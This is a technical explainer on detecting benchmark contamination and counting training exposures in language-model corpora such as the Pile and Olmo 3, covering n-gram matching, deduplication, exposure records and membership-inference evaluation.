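Researchers can search for similar meaning instead of similar wording by using a separate model to turn each text into a list of numbers called an embedding. They then compute the cosine similarity of two embeddings, *u* · *v* / (|*u*| |*v*|), which is 1 when they point in the same direction. *ToolFlow* counts a tool as leaked when the similarity is above 0.9. This method can find semantic duplicates, texts with the same content in different words, but two questions on the same topic may also score highly even when neither reveals the other's answer.

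### One question under several rules

Suppose the item is "Which planet in our solar system has the shortest day?" and the correct answer is Jupiter. Three invented training texts come close to it:

- **Quiz page:** "Which planet in our solar system has the shortest year? Mercury."
- **Forum post:** "Does anyone know which planet in our solar system has the shortest day? My son's homework is due tomorrow."
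- **Astronomy article:** "Jupiter turns once in just under ten hours, so its days are shorter than those of any other planet."

The question has ten words, so it contains six runs of five words. After removing capitals and punctuation, the rules give these results:

| Rule | Quiz page | Forum post | Astronomy article |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact question | No | Yes | No |
| Any shared run of 8 words | Yes | Yes | No |
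| Any shared run of 13 words | No | No | No |
| At least 80% of the 5-word runs found | Yes (5 of 6) | Yes (6 of 6) | No (0 of 6) |
| Jaccard similarity of at least 0.5, on 5-word runs | Yes (0.63) | No (0.40) | No (0) |
| Exact question and answer in the same text | No | No | No |

The 13-word rule cannot match this question because the question is too short. The Jaccard rule matches the quiz page, which has a different question and answer. It does not match the forum post, which contains the exact question, because the post's extra words lower the similarity. Of the three, only the astronomy article reveals the answer, and every rule in the table misses it.

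The forum post matches the question but does not include the answer. Training on the post involves predicting the words of the question, so the post counts as exposure for a researcher who measures loss on the question. Nothing in it would help the model answer "Jupiter", so it is weak evidence that a correct answer came from memory.

That would change if someone replied "Jupiter" 300 words further down the page, because the document would then contain both parts and the last rule in the table would give "Yes". But the packing might have put the reply in a different sequence from the question, in which case the question was not in the model's context when it trained on the answer. The researcher can check this only by reading the hit and looking up where the sequences were cut.

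Reading the matching documents also helps separate copies of a benchmark from ordinary quotation. If a test passage contains a famous sentence, the corpus may include that sentence many times for reasons unrelated to the test. The infini-gram team points out that it is debatable whether this is contamination or just quotation that a model will also encounter in normal use.

### What developers have removed

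The Pile's developers left benchmark overlaps in the corpus. Gao, Biderman and colleagues (2021) argue in *The Pile* that nobody can predict which benchmarks people will use in future, so any list of benchmarks to filter out would become outdated. They ask people who evaluate models trained on the Pile to remove the overlaps from their own comparisons. Anyone testing Pythia on a benchmark therefore has to search the training data for its items. The Pile's test documents also need checking, because Gao and colleagues warn that some may have duplicates in the training set.

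The Allen Institute wrote a search tool called decon for Olmo 3. Ettinger and colleagues focused on midtraining and the long-context stage, because earlier research suggests that models memorise most strongly near the end of training. A researcher who wants to know whether Olmo 3 trained on a question still has to search the much larger pretraining mix. The team searched for every split of every benchmark in its evaluation suite, including the training splits, because some of its evaluations use training questions to get a larger sample.

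The tool samples n-grams from a training document at regular intervals and looks them up in an index of benchmark n-grams. After a hit, it moves outwards in both directions and collects further matches, dropping a benchmark item as a candidate after 11 misses. It then calculates the overlap

*O* = Σ idf(n-grams that the item and the passage share) / Σ idf(all n-grams in the item),

where idf, or inverse document frequency, is a weight that is larger for rarer n-grams. A shared "which of the following is" adds little to the score, and an unusual name adds a lot.

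decon calculates this overlap separately for each part of the item. If there is a question and an answer, the question gets a weight of 0.75 and the answer 0.25. With a passage as well, the weights are 0.7 for the question, 0.2 for the answer and 0.1 for the passage. Short questions are weaker evidence, so if a question has *N* distinct n-grams and *N* is below 20, the tool multiplies the question's weight by 0.5 + 0.5*N*/20 and moves the rest to the other parts.

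With the default five-token runs and one token per word, the planet question has *N* = 6, and its weight falls from 0.75 to about 0.49. The forum post contains the whole question but no answer, so it would score about 0.49. A page that also named Jupiter next to the question would score 1.

For reproducing the scores, the code is a better guide than the written description. The appendix says short texts need stronger matches, but one of its printed formulas leaves the overlap unchanged for lengths up to 20 and reduces it by a fifth for lengths of 50 or more, which would make long matches harder to accept.

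The first version of decon missed two reading tests, SQuAD because of a preprocessing error and DROP because its questions are short and its passages are long. To fix the DROP problem, the team began scoring the parts of each item separately. For multiple-choice tests, the team switched from matching the letters A to D to matching the full answers.

Much of what the tool found was in existing public datasets, such as Flan and Nemotron. Some of these datasets contained complete validation or test splits, with fixed phrases inserted between the fields. The team removed more than 60,000 training examples for DROP alone.

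A match did not reliably mean a higher score. Ettinger and colleagues trained for 100 billion tokens on midtraining data with the contamination and again without it. Removing it lowered scores substantially on DROP, SQuAD and the Minerva mathematics test. Some of the decline may come from losing similar practice questions, since the team also removed the training splits. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems that had leaked completely, the model did better without the leaked copies. They cite the difference in format between the copies and the test as the explanation.

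The K2-Horizon team used decon on all its training data, but raised the run length for questions from five tokens to eight and removed the whole document whenever the score was 0.85 or higher. *K2-Horizon* reports 197,149 matches in 88,625 documents. MMLU and its harder successor, MMLU-Pro, account for 84.6% of the matches. About 172,000 of the matches scored at least 0.95, so most were close to exact copies.

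The team scanned for 208 benchmarks but removed matches only for the 18 whose results it reports. A researcher who tests the model on one of the others can't assume that its questions were removed. If the team kept decon's default weights, pages that copy a question without its answer also stayed in the training data, because the question alone scores at most 0.75, which is too low for removal.

*K2-Horizon* also acknowledges that the search will not find paraphrased or translated items. Translation is a growing problem because developers now machine-translate training text on a large scale. Idahl and colleagues, for example, released a corpus of English web text translated into 36 languages, without removing benchmark items from it. They consider the risk low because a small model trained on the English originals did about equally well whether or not they had removed text that matched benchmark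 items. But an English search of the translated corpus would miss any test question in it.

### Completing text without a match

If a model can continue a long, unusual passage word for word, the natural explanation is that it trained on the passage. Liu and colleagues tested how well this explanation agrees with n-gram rules by removing passages from the training data and retraining the model.

Researchers trained models with about 300 million to 2.8 billion parameters on 33.6 billion tokens of educational web text. They then gave each model the first 25 tokens of every training document and checked whether it produced the next 25 exactly. The 1.6-billion-parameter model did so for 151,598 documents.

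For each of these 50-token sequences, the researchers deleted every matching stretch of 50 tokens from the training data. With *n* = 50, a stretch matched only if it was identical. With smaller values, sharing any run of *n* tokens was enough. They then trained a new model from scratch on what was left. Such a model, trained in the same way but without the text in question, is called a counterfactual model. For the 1.6-billion-parameter size, the results were:

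| Run length *n* | Training tokens kept | Sequences still completed |
|---|---|---|
| 50 (exact) | 99.95% | 40.1% |
| 20 | 99.4% | 8.0% |
| 10 | 98.4% | 2.6% |
| 5 | 69.1% | 1.1% |

After exact filtering, the new model could still complete about 40% of the sequences, although none of them appeared verbatim in its training data. After the strictest filtering, it could complete about 1%, or roughly 1,650 sequences. The other model sizes gave similar results, with the smallest completing slightly more (48% after exact filtering and 1.8% after the strictest).

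Near-duplicates explain many of the sequences a model can still complete after exact matches are filtered out of its training data. One such sequence quotes the Sixth Amendment to the US Constitution, and the filtered data still contained other quotations of it with slightly different punctuation or a few words missing. Others come from website templates, such as a genealogy site that uses the same sentences for thousands of surnames. A model trained on the site's other pages can complete a new one by inserting the right name.

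As the filter becomes stricter, the remaining sequences are increasingly simple patterns. At *n* = 5 they include the alphabet, the ten times table and a list of consecutive dates. A model doesn't need to have seen a particular copy of the alphabet to continue from H to I. To check this, Liu and colleagues gave the remaining sequences to GPT-2 XL, an older model trained on different data. It completed a larger share of them when the filter was stricter, as expected if they are mostly predictable patterns.

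The researchers also searched the original training data for passages fewer than 20 token edits away from six surviving sequences, and found near-duplicates of all six. The sample is tiny because the search required a lot of computation, but nothing in the study suggests that the models invented a long, distinctive passage.

No single run length reliably separates copies from ordinary text. A search for long runs can miss a copy if a word has been changed every so often. Shorter runs match so much ordinary text that the filter deletes almost a third of the corpus, and the model can still complete some of the sequences. The best length also depends on the text, since eight shared tokens are much weaker evidence of copying in a legal disclaimer than in a poem.

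Someone who knows the rule can also get around it on purpose. Liu and colleagues took texts of about 250 tokens that were too recent for the models to have trained on, and made up to 2,000 altered copies of each. In one method, they replaced tokens at regular intervals with random ones, such as every fourth token, which guarantees that no copy shares a run of four tokens with the original. In another, they randomly switched letters between upper and lower case, which changes the tokens.

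They then trained existing models further on the altered copies. After training on copies in which half the tokens were random, even a model with 0.5 billion parameters could complete the original text exactly. Cutting the text into short pieces surrounded by random tokens mostly failed. A dishonest developer could use the successful methods to train on a benchmark while reporting no n-gram overlap. This is much less likely to happen by accident, and the researchers could not produce the effect with natural text. When the training data is public, outsiders can look for the altered copies, though they would need a different search.

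### What "no match found" is worth

If the files are complete and the search works, finding no exact match shows that the item's wording was not in the text searched. For a long, distinctive item, this rules out the simplest kind of memorisation, in which the model trained on the whole item and repeats it. It is little evidence against edited copies and almost no evidence against paraphrases, translations or articles that happen to give the answer.

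A "no match" result is more informative if the researcher also reports the longest matching run. In the infini-gram measurements, runs of about six tokens were typical of unrelated text. A 60-token question whose longest match is seven tokens therefore looks like any other new text, but one with a 25-token match deserves a closer look, even if the rule for declaring a match required 30.

The researcher can also measure how much the search misses by altering a few hundred passages known to be in the corpus and searching for the altered versions. Some passages would get light edits, such as a few changed words or different formatting, and others would be paraphrased. If the search finds 95% of the lightly edited passages and 5% of the paraphrased ones, then finding no match for an evaluation item is good evidence that the corpus has no lightly edited copy of it, but almost no evidence that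 the corpus has no paraphrase.

A search that finds nothing is even weaker evidence that an item is absent when developers have already filtered the corpus. The K2-Horizon team deleted every document that scored above its threshold for the 18 benchmarks, so repeating its search on the filtered data should find nothing, which would show only that the deletion worked. Any remaining contamination is of a kind that the team's rule can't detect, so a second search is useful only if it uses a different rule.

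## Counting exposures under deduplication, upsampling and repeated passes

If a search finds ten copies of a test question in a corpus, the model may have trained on the question nine, fifteen or seventy times. The number depends on how much of the corpus the training run covered, how many passes it made, and whether the developers deliberately repeated some documents. Deduplication happens earlier and changes how many copies the search can find.

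### Copies and times seen

Magar and Schwartz (2022) made this distinction early, in *Data Contamination*. They continued pretraining BERT, an older language model that learns by filling in hidden words, on a mixture of Wikipedia text and labelled test examples from SST-5. SST-5 is a set of film-review sentences with five grades of sentiment. They then trained the model on the SST-5 task and measured how much more accurate it was on those test examples than on others from the same set.

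| Copies in the corpus | Passes | Times seen | Extra accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 10 | 2.07 |
| 10 | 5 | 50 | 6.87 |
| 50 | 1 | 50 | 7.73 |

With ten copies, increasing the passes from one to five more than tripled the advantage. The two runs with 50 exposures gave similar results, although one corpus had five times as many copies as the other. Three results on one small dataset can't show that an extra pass is equivalent to extra copies, but they show that the number of copies is not very informative without the number of passes. Magar and Schwartz point out that most work on memorisation reported only the number of copies.

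BERT hides each token with a probability of 15%, so in 50 exposures to a labelled example it had to predict the label only seven or eight times. Pythia and OLMo predict every token, so each exposure to an answer trains them on it.

The number of copies in a corpus is easy to confuse with the number of exposures in training. Nik Khah (2026), in *Detectable Only Where It Is Confounded*, used the infini-gram index to count exact copies of sentences from six novels in the Pile and in the main pretraining corpus of OLMo 2. Such a count can understate exposure, because the index finds only exact copies and its OLMo 2 version leaves out the last stage of training. It can also overstate exposure for the standard Pythia models, whose training left out a tenth of the Pile, although Nik Khah argues that it never does. For these models, a sentence with ten copies in the Pile has about nine exposures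 on average, and a sentence with one copy has about a 10% chance of none.

A sentence's count in one corpus is also a poor predictor of its count in another. A sentence from the middle of *Moby Dick* had about 100 copies in the OLMo 2 corpus and ten in the Pile, while one from the Sherlock Holmes stories had five in OLMo 2 and fourteen in the Pile. Across 747 sentences, the rank correlation between the two counts was 0.15.

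### Where the first pass ends

The number of passes is the number of tokens in the training run divided by the number in the corpus. For the deduplicated Pythia models, this is 299.9 billion / 207 billion, or about 1.45. Each step uses 2,097,152 tokens, so the first pass ends near step 98,700. The remaining 44,300 steps cover about 45% of the text a second time.

The original OLMo 7B was also trained for more than one pass. *CheckMIABench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the first pass ended after 452,000 of 556,000 steps and that the rest of the run used a new shuffle of the same corpus. The extra 104,000 steps are enough to repeat about 23% of the text.

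| Pretraining run | Tokens in the corpus | Tokens trained on | Passes | Exposures per copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, standard | 334 billion | 299.9 billion | 0.90 | One for 90% of the text, none for 10% |
| Pythia, deduplicated | 207 billion | 299.9 billion | 1.45 | Two for 45%, one for 55% |
| OLMo 7B | About 2 trillion | About 2.5 trillion | 1.23 | Two for 23%, one for 77% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 5.93 trillion | 5.93 trillion | 1.00 | One |
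| Olmo 3 32B | 5.93 trillion | 5.5 trillion | 0.93 | One for 93%, none for 7% |

Small differences in reported dataset size can change the exposure count. Biderman and colleagues give the size of the standard Pile as 334 billion tokens in one place and 300 billion in another. The smaller figure would make the standard run exactly one pass, with no unused text.

Rounding probably also explains why papers give different steps for the end of Pythia's first pass. Lesci, Meister and colleagues (2024), in *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles*, put it at step 95,000 and describe the run as about 1.5 passes. Dividing 143,000 steps by 1.5 gives 95,333. Wang and colleagues put it at about step 98,500, which is close to the result from the token counts. That result is also approximate, because "207 billion" could be anything from 206.5 to 207.5 billion, which puts the boundary between about steps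 98,470 and 98,940. For OLMo 7B, dividing by the 1.25 passes that Wang and colleagues report would put the boundary 7,200 steps too early.

For a researcher who wants only first exposures, cutting too early is safer than cutting too late. Stopping at step 95,000 leaves out about 4% of the corpus but includes no repeated text. Stopping at step 100,000 would count about 1,300 steps of repeated text as first exposures.

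These calculations assume that the model finished one pass before starting the next. This is uncertain for Pythia, because a later version of its loader shuffles the documents of all passes together. If the original loader also did this with two passes and stopped at the same point, the model would have trained on about 52% of the text twice, 40% once and 8% not at all.

A researcher could use the published batches to check whether the loader kept the passes separate or mixed them. They could pick a few hundred long, distinctive passages at random from the deduplicated Pile and search for each one in the batches before step 98,000. Almost none should appear twice if the passes were separate, compared with about a quarter if they were mixed.

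### The second pass uses different sequences

On the second pass, the loader reorders the documents before joining them into packed sequences, so the cuts fall in new places. Lesci and colleagues therefore warn that the second part of the Pythia run contains the same documents but not necessarily the same sequences. A program that looks for repeats by comparing whole sequences would find almost none.

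The second pass cuts the text at new points, which may split a passage that was whole in the first pass. Because the second pass is incomplete, it may include only one of the two parts. In any given pass, a 200-token passage has about a 10% chance of being cut, and a 1,000-token passage nearly 50%. The text before the passage also changes, which affects Pythia's predictions because the model can use tokens from earlier documents in the same sequence.

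The second pass also makes the two versions of Pythia harder to compare. *What a Cross-Model Fixed-Point Census Can and Cannot Arbitrate About Repetition* (2026) points out that this pass restores some of the repetition that deduplication removed. A document with two copies in the standard Pile gets about 1.8 exposures on average in the standard run and 1.45 in the deduplicated run, which keeps only one copy. A document that never had a duplicate gets more exposures in the deduplicated run, averaging 1.45 compared with 0.9 in the standard run.

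### What deduplication removes

The simplest deduplication method removes exact copies. A program computes a hash, a short number derived from the text, for each document and keeps one document per hash. Ettinger and colleagues used this method to cut the web pages for Olmo 3 from 38.7 billion to 12.8 billion. An extra comma changes the hash, so the method leaves near-copies in place.

MinHash finds near-copies by estimating their Jaccard similarity. For Olmo 3, the program lists every run of five tokens in a document, uses a hash function to turn each run into a number, and keeps the smallest. The probability that two documents have the same smallest number equals their Jaccard similarity, *J*. The program repeats this with other hash functions until it has 26 groups of 11 numbers per document. It marks two documents as possible duplicates if all 11 numbers agree in at least one group, which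 happens with probability

1 − (1 − *J*¹¹)²⁶.

The chance that the program flags two pages as possible duplicates is over 99.9% for a similarity of 0.9, about 90% for 0.8, 40% for 0.7 and 1% for 0.5. The program then checks the flagged pages more carefully and keeps the most recent version of each page. This step left 9.8 billion documents.

The similarity threshold for treating two documents as duplicates varies between projects and types of text. For Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues aimed for 0.80 on web pages and 0.75 on scientific PDFs, while Biderman and colleagues used 0.87 for the Pile. Two web pages with a similarity of 0.83 would probably both survive in the deduplicated Pile, but one of them would usually be removed under the Olmo 3 rule. Biderman and colleagues deduplicated only the training text, so it differs from the held-out text.

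To save computation, the Olmo 3 team divided the web pages into 32 parts and searched each one separately for near-duplicates, so the search also missed copies that were in different parts. If the division was random, thirty slightly different copies of a page would be spread over about twenty parts, and about twenty copies would remain.

The third method removes repeated passages from within documents. Ettinger and colleagues used a suffix array to find every string of at least 500 bytes (roughly 80 English words) that occurred more than once in the same part of the corpus. This removed 14% of the remaining text. They also deleted short pieces of unique text between repeated passages. The main text of their report says that at least one copy of each repeated string stayed in the corpus, but the appendix describes removing every occurrence. This discrepancy could determine whether a model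 saw a benchmark's reading passage once or not at all, so a researcher should search the released text.

Software histories are a difficult case because each file exists in many nearly identical versions. *Git History Is a Pangenome* (2026) reports that deduplication tools treat each version as a separate document. Some coding benchmarks ask a model to fix a real bug, and the correct fix usually stays in the file after the programmers add it. The study found such fixes in a median of 18 later versions on a project's main branch, and 24 with other branches included. Deleting the version that introduced the fix would therefore leave the answer in many others.

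### A question on thirty pages

Suppose thirty 1,000-word web pages quote the same 40-word benchmark question but are otherwise unique. Exact deduplication keeps them all because no two pages are identical.

MinHash keeps them too. Each page has 996 runs of five words, and any two pages share only the 36 runs inside the question. Their Jaccard similarity is

36 / (996 + 996 − 36) ≈ 0.02,

far below any of the thresholds above. To reach 0.80, the pages could have at most 44 words each, so there would be room for only four words besides the question. The question is about 240 bytes long, so a search for repeated strings of 500 bytes also misses it.

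After all three kinds of deduplication, a single full pass still gives the model 30 exposures to the question. A run of 1.45 passes gives it between 30 and 60, with an average of about 43. The researcher can confidently say that the corpus has no duplicate documents, but can infer almost nothing from that about how often the model trained on the question.

Deduplication can also change whether the model sees the answer. If two quiz pages differ only in that one includes the answers, the program may treat them as duplicates and keep the newer one. The questions stay in the corpus either way, but the answers are lost if only the older page had them.

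### How Olmo 3 repeats chosen documents

Ettinger and colleagues removed duplicates aggressively so that they could decide for themselves what to repeat. They sorted the web pages into 24 topics and divided each topic into 20 levels of quality, as judged by an automatic classifier. They then chose a curve for each topic that sets the average number of copies at each quality level:

*f*(*x*) = *C*(*x* − 0.4)ᵖ *e*^(*λ*(*x* − 0.4)) for *x* ≥ 0.4, and 0 otherwise.

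Here *x* is the page's quality rank within its topic, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best. The curve drops the bottom 40% of pages and rises with quality above that. For each topic, the team looked for values of *C*, *p* and *λ* that produced the desired amount of text without repeating the best 5% of pages more than seven times on average.

If the thirty pages with the test question were in this collection, twelve might fall in the bottom 40%, fifteen might appear once, and three might appear seven times. The model would then get 15 + 21 = 36 exposures from 18 pages. All would happen in what the developers call one epoch, because they added the copies before training began.

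Repetition also varies by type of text. The last column here shows the tokens in the training mix divided by those in the source pool.

| Source | Pool | Mix | Average copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages | 8.14 trillion | 4.51 trillion | 0.55 |
| Scientific PDFs | 972 billion | 805 billion | 0.83 |
| Code | 137 billion | 409 billion | 3.0 |
| Research papers in LaTeX | 21.4 billion | 50.8 billion | 2.4 |
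| Mathematical web pages | 34.1 billion | 152 billion | 4.5 |
| Wikipedia and Wikibooks | 3.69 billion | 2.51 billion | 0.68 |

These averages don't show how often the model trained on a particular document. The web average of 0.55, for example, covers pages with seven copies and pages with none. The number of documents in the mix appears to include repeated copies. Ettinger and colleagues describe it as a count of unique documents, but they list 526 million code documents from a pool of 167 million.

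### Further exposures in later stages

Olmo 3's midtraining reuses some pretraining text. It includes 22.4 billion tokens of web pages from the top 10% by quality, which are also the pages that pretraining repeats most. The team drew them from a pool of 1.32 trillion tokens, so a given page in that pool has about a 1.7% chance of being included.

Two-thirds of the data for the long-document stage then comes from the midtraining mix. For the 7-billion-parameter model, that is 33 billion of the roughly 100 billion midtraining tokens, so a page used in midtraining has about a one-in-three chance of appearing again. For the 32-billion-parameter model, the stage is twice as long and the chance is about two in three, if the team sampled without repeats. A high-quality page could therefore appear seven times in pretraining, an eighth time in midtraining and a ninth in the long-document stage.

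Ettinger and colleagues averaged two midtraining runs for the larger model, much as the OLMo 2 team did, so a page in the midtraining mix has one exposure in each run rather than two in a row.

Some of the later exposures are reworded. Ettinger and colleagues used another language model to rewrite high-quality pages from FineMath, a collection of mathematical web pages that they had already repeated about 4.5 times in pretraining. A problem from one of these pages could appear several times in its original wording and again in a reworded version that an exact search would miss.

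They also generated 100 new problems similar to each of the 7,500 training problems in MATH, a mathematics benchmark. A model trained on these has had closer practice than a count of zero exact matches suggests. In the midtraining code data, about half of the documents have their middle section moved to the end to teach the model to fill gaps. A search would miss any passage that crosses one of the cuts.

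### What to record

An exposure record should list each exposure separately, with the matching rule, the strength of the match, the training step and stage, and whether the answer was present. The planet question from the last section could have the following record in the deduplicated Pythia 6.9B. The entries are invented, assuming separate passes.

| Text | Match | Step | Pass | Correct answer in the same sequence |
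|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forum post | Exact question | 12,208 | First | No |
| Astronomy article | Same fact in other words, found by reading | 41,007 | First | Yes |
| Quiz page | 5 of 6 five-word runs | 80,400 | First | No |
| Forum post | Exact question | 120,350 | Second | Yes |

Here the forum page includes the reply "Jupiter". In the first pass, the question and the reply fall in different sequences, and in the second pass they fall in the same one. By checkpoint 81,000, the model had trained on the exact question once, without the answer in the same sequence. By the end of training, it had trained on the question twice, once with the answer. A total of four exposures would be correct under a loose enough counting rule, but it would not show how many were exact matches, when they occurred or whether they included the answer.

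For longer items, the record should give counts for several lengths of match. Nik Khah found that a 140-word paragraph from a book usually has no exact copies, even when the corpus contains many copies of the book, because small differences in formatting break the match. Sentences of 10 to 16 words from the same books typically had tens of copies. A record with only the paragraph's count would make a frequently repeated passage look new.

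The record should also distinguish stages with a count of zero from stages that nobody searched, such as the last stage of OLMo 2. Even a zero can result from a technical fault, since an offline index may also return nothing. Nik Khah therefore begins each batch of searches with the opening words of *Pride and Prejudice*, which are certainly in the corpus, and rejects the batch if the index returns no copies.

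## Comparing text a model has seen with text it has not reached yet

An exposure record gives the step at which a model trained on a text, but not how that training changed the model. To measure the change, a researcher can choose a checkpoint and compare its loss on texts from earlier in the training order with its loss on texts from later, which the model has not yet seen. If the developers shuffled the data, the two groups should be similar in difficulty and subject matter, so a difference in loss is evidence of the effect of exposure.

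Suppose a researcher takes the Pythia 6.9B checkpoint from step 80,000 and samples 1,000 training sequences from the thousand steps before it and 1,000 from the thousand steps after. Both samples contain code, web pages, novels and papers in roughly the same proportions. If the average loss is 2.30 nats per token on the earlier sample and 2.32 on the later one, and the gap is too large to be due to chance, recent exposure lowered the loss by about 0.02 nats per token.

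The researcher's paragraph from the old novel appears in the training data at step 80,400, which this checkpoint had not yet reached. If the model already predicts the paragraph unusually well, training on that copy can't be the reason.

### Conditions for a fair comparison

The cut must fall within the first pass, because on a second pass the model has already trained on the text after the cut. For the deduplicated Pythia models, the cut can be no later than about step 98,500 if the loader kept the passes separate. If the loader mixed them, about half of the text just after step 97,000 would have appeared once before that step.

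The comparison also works only if the developers actually shuffled the text. If they put easier or better text last, the two groups would differ even for a model that had trained on neither. For the same reason, both groups should come from the same stage of training. A split between pretraining and midtraining would compare ordinary web text with text the developers selected for quality.

Copies on both sides of the checkpoint are harder to avoid. Olmo 3's pretraining mix includes some web pages seven times. If the copies are scattered at random and the checkpoint is halfway through the run, a copy just after the checkpoint has only a 1 in 64 chance that the other six also come later. The researcher can search for each sampled text and discard it if another copy appears before the checkpoint. The same rule has to apply to both groups, because otherwise the earlier group keeps more of the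 common, repetitive text that is easy to predict.

Packing can also put the two halves of a document on opposite sides of the cut. By step 97,000, the deduplicated models had used about 98% of the first pass. If one half of a document comes after that step, the model has almost certainly trained on the other half, and may have learned the characters' names and the subject from it. This is equally true of sequences before the cut, so the comparison is still fair, but it measures what training on those exact words adds to training on the rest of the document. To measure the effect of a whole document, the researcher should use documents that fit in one sequence.

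An earlier cut reduces both problems. With a cut a fifth of the way through the pass, a later text with one other copy has an 80% chance of being new to the model, compared with 2% for a cut at step 97,000. But the researcher then has to study a less trained model.

### Why held-out text is often a poor substitute

Without a training order, researchers need another source of unseen text. Many take members from before the developers collected the training data and non-members from after. WikiMIA, a widely used test set, takes members from Wikipedia pages about events before 2017 and non-members from pages about events after the start of 2023. A method can do well on this test by separating the pages by date, regardless of what the model learned.

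A blind baseline is a classifier that tests whether members can be told from non-members using only the text, with no access to the model. A common version counts the words in each text, learns from 80% of the examples which words are typical of each group, and predicts which group each remaining text belongs to. If this works, a membership inference method could succeed on the same test without detecting any trace of training.

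In *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024) built blind baselines that beat the best reported method on each of eight published test sets. Five of the results follow. For the first and the last three, the score is the share of members found when the method wrongly flags the stated share of non-members.

| Test set | Score | Best method using the model | Blind baseline |
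|---|---|---|---|
| WikiMIA | Members found at 5% false alarms | 43.2% | 94.7% |
| BookMIA (books) | AUC | 0.880 | 0.914 |
| Project Gutenberg books | Members found at 1% false alarms | 18.8% | 55.1% |
| LAION-MI (image captions) | Members found at 1% false alarms | 2.5% | 8.9% |
| arXiv papers from two successive months | Members found at 1% false alarms | 2.5% | 2.7% |

On WikiMIA, looking for the latest date in each text found 52.3% of members, more than any method that used the model. Choosing texts from closer dates helps, but Das and colleagues still found differences between arXiv papers from February and March 2023. The March papers were about 25 times as likely to contain "GPT-4", which came out that month, or a marker from a conference template.

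Groups matched on one feature can still differ on others. Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2024) describe in *SoK* a set of Project Gutenberg books whose publication years were similar for members and non-members. Word counts still separated the groups almost perfectly, because the website had changed the standard text at the start and end of its files. With the first and last tenth of each book removed, the blind AUC was still 0.89.

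A random split avoids the problem with dates. The Pile has a validation set from the same sources as its training set, and Meeus and colleagues measured blind AUCs close to 0.5 for most sources on random samples from the two sets. The split is therefore a reasonable basis for testing the standard Pythia models. It is less suitable for the deduplicated ones, because EleutherAI deduplicated only the training text. If a rare document has two copies, deduplication removes one when both are in the training set but leaves both when they are in the validation set. Wang and colleagues point out that removing validation text that matches the training set doesn't fix this, because the two validation copies match only each other. The developers would have had to deduplicate the whole dataset before splitting it.

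Held-out text can also overlap with training text. In *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024) measured what share of the seven-word runs in the Pile's held-out documents also occur in its training set. The average was 32.5% for Wikipedia and 76.9% for the code site GitHub. A model can therefore have trained on much of the wording of a held-out document.

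Keeping only held-out texts with little overlap addresses this problem but makes the groups less alike. Duan and colleagues tried a 20% overlap limit and retested the deduplicated Pythia 12B. Meeus and colleagues later ran a blind baseline on the same filtered data.

| Source | Loss AUC, unfiltered | Loss AUC, filtered | Blind AUC, unfiltered | Blind AUC, filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 0.516 | 0.666 | 0.497 | 0.580 |
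| arXiv | 0.527 | 0.787 | 0.502 | 0.730 |
| PubMed | 0.506 | 0.780 | 0.481 | 0.783 |
| GitHub | 0.678 | 0.878 | 0.507 | 0.860 |

After filtering, loss seems to reveal membership quite well because the filter kept the most unusual held-out texts, and unusual text is harder to predict whether or not the model trained on the other texts. On PubMed, a classifier that did not use the model did equally well.

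### Standard methods on a clean split

Wang and colleagues used the before-and-after comparison to build their benchmark, CheckMIABench. For the deduplicated Pythia models, they took the checkpoint at step 97,000, sampled members from all earlier steps, and sampled non-members from steps 97,000 to 98,500. For the original OLMo 7B, they used the checkpoint at step 400,000 and took non-members from steps 401,000 to 452,000, near the end of the first pass. The 1,000-step gap between the OLMo checkpoint and the first non-members protects against small indexing mistakes.

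They then trained blind baselines on four representations of the text. The AUCs were between 0.490 and 0.505 for Pythia's data and between 0.491 and 0.496 for OLMo's. These results are consistent with what shuffling should produce, though a better classifier might still find a difference between the groups.

On these groups, standard membership inference methods did no better than the blind baselines. The Pythia column gives the range over five model sizes, from 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters.

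| Method | What it measures | AUC, Pythia | AUC, OLMo 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss | Average loss on the text | 0.506–0.513 | 0.505 |
| Min-K | Loss on the least expected tokens only | 0.489–0.502 | 0.504 |
| Min-K++ | As Min-K, adjusted for the other tokens the model considered | 0.489–0.499 | 0.490 |
| Zlib | Loss relative to how far a compression program shrinks the text | 0.499–0.500 | 0.499 |
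| MoPe | How much small random changes to the weights raise the loss | 0.487–0.504 | Not tested |
| ReCaLL | How much putting other text in front changes the loss | 0.487–0.498 | 0.521 |

*Detecting Training Data of Large Language Models via Expectation Maximization* (2024) reports a similar result on an earlier checkpoint-based benchmark for OLMo. Every method scored near chance on the random split, but the paper's own method scored almost perfectly on splits whose members and non-members were easier to tell apart.

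Exposure could still have a small effect that these results missed. Each AUC comes from 1,000 members and 1,000 non-members and has a standard error of about 0.013, so the test would usually miss a true AUC of 0.52. In the Hubble experiment, a single exposure gave an AUC of only 0.529 on a larger model. The CheckMIABench members also come from the whole run up to the cut, so the model had trained on them 48,500 steps earlier on average. Duan and colleagues found that recently seen members are noticeably easier to detect, so sampling close to the cut should make a small effect easier to find.

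The results for Pythia 2.8B have a further problem, because Kuditipudi and colleagues found that the model published as the deduplicated version matches the standard training order. By step 97,000, it would have trained on about 61% of the standard Pile, regardless of where those texts appear in the deduplicated order. The "members" and "non-members" would then be equally likely to have been in its training data, and every method, however good, would score about 0.5. Duan and colleagues had noticed in 2024 that this model stayed near chance throughout training while the other sizes did not.

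### A stricter filter and higher scores

*OLMO-DETECT* (Shi, Xiang and colleagues, 2026), a newer benchmark for OLMo 2, reports more success. It covers pretraining, midtraining and post-training, and tests the finished models instead of intermediate checkpoints. The researchers took non-members from held-out data or from parts of the original sources that the developers had not used.

To check that these texts were new to the models, they used infini-gram to search the training data for every 13-token run in each text. They kept a text only if fewer than 20% of its runs had a match. A 200-token text has 188 such runs, so at most 37 could match. The texts that passed had an average overlap of 5.31%. No candidate from arXiv or Algebraic Stack, a collection of mathematical proofs and code, passed the filter, so the benchmark leaves out both. A before-and-after comparison could still include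 these sources, since it needs equal overlap in the two groups rather than low overlap.

Shi and colleagues then chose members to match the non-members. Where the developers had selected documents by a quality score, Shi and colleagues took members just above the threshold and non-members just below it. They also matched the dates, where available, and the total length. They used a program that repeatedly swapped members in and out to bring the two groups' word frequencies closer together. The blind baseline had an average AUC of 0.50 on the matched data.

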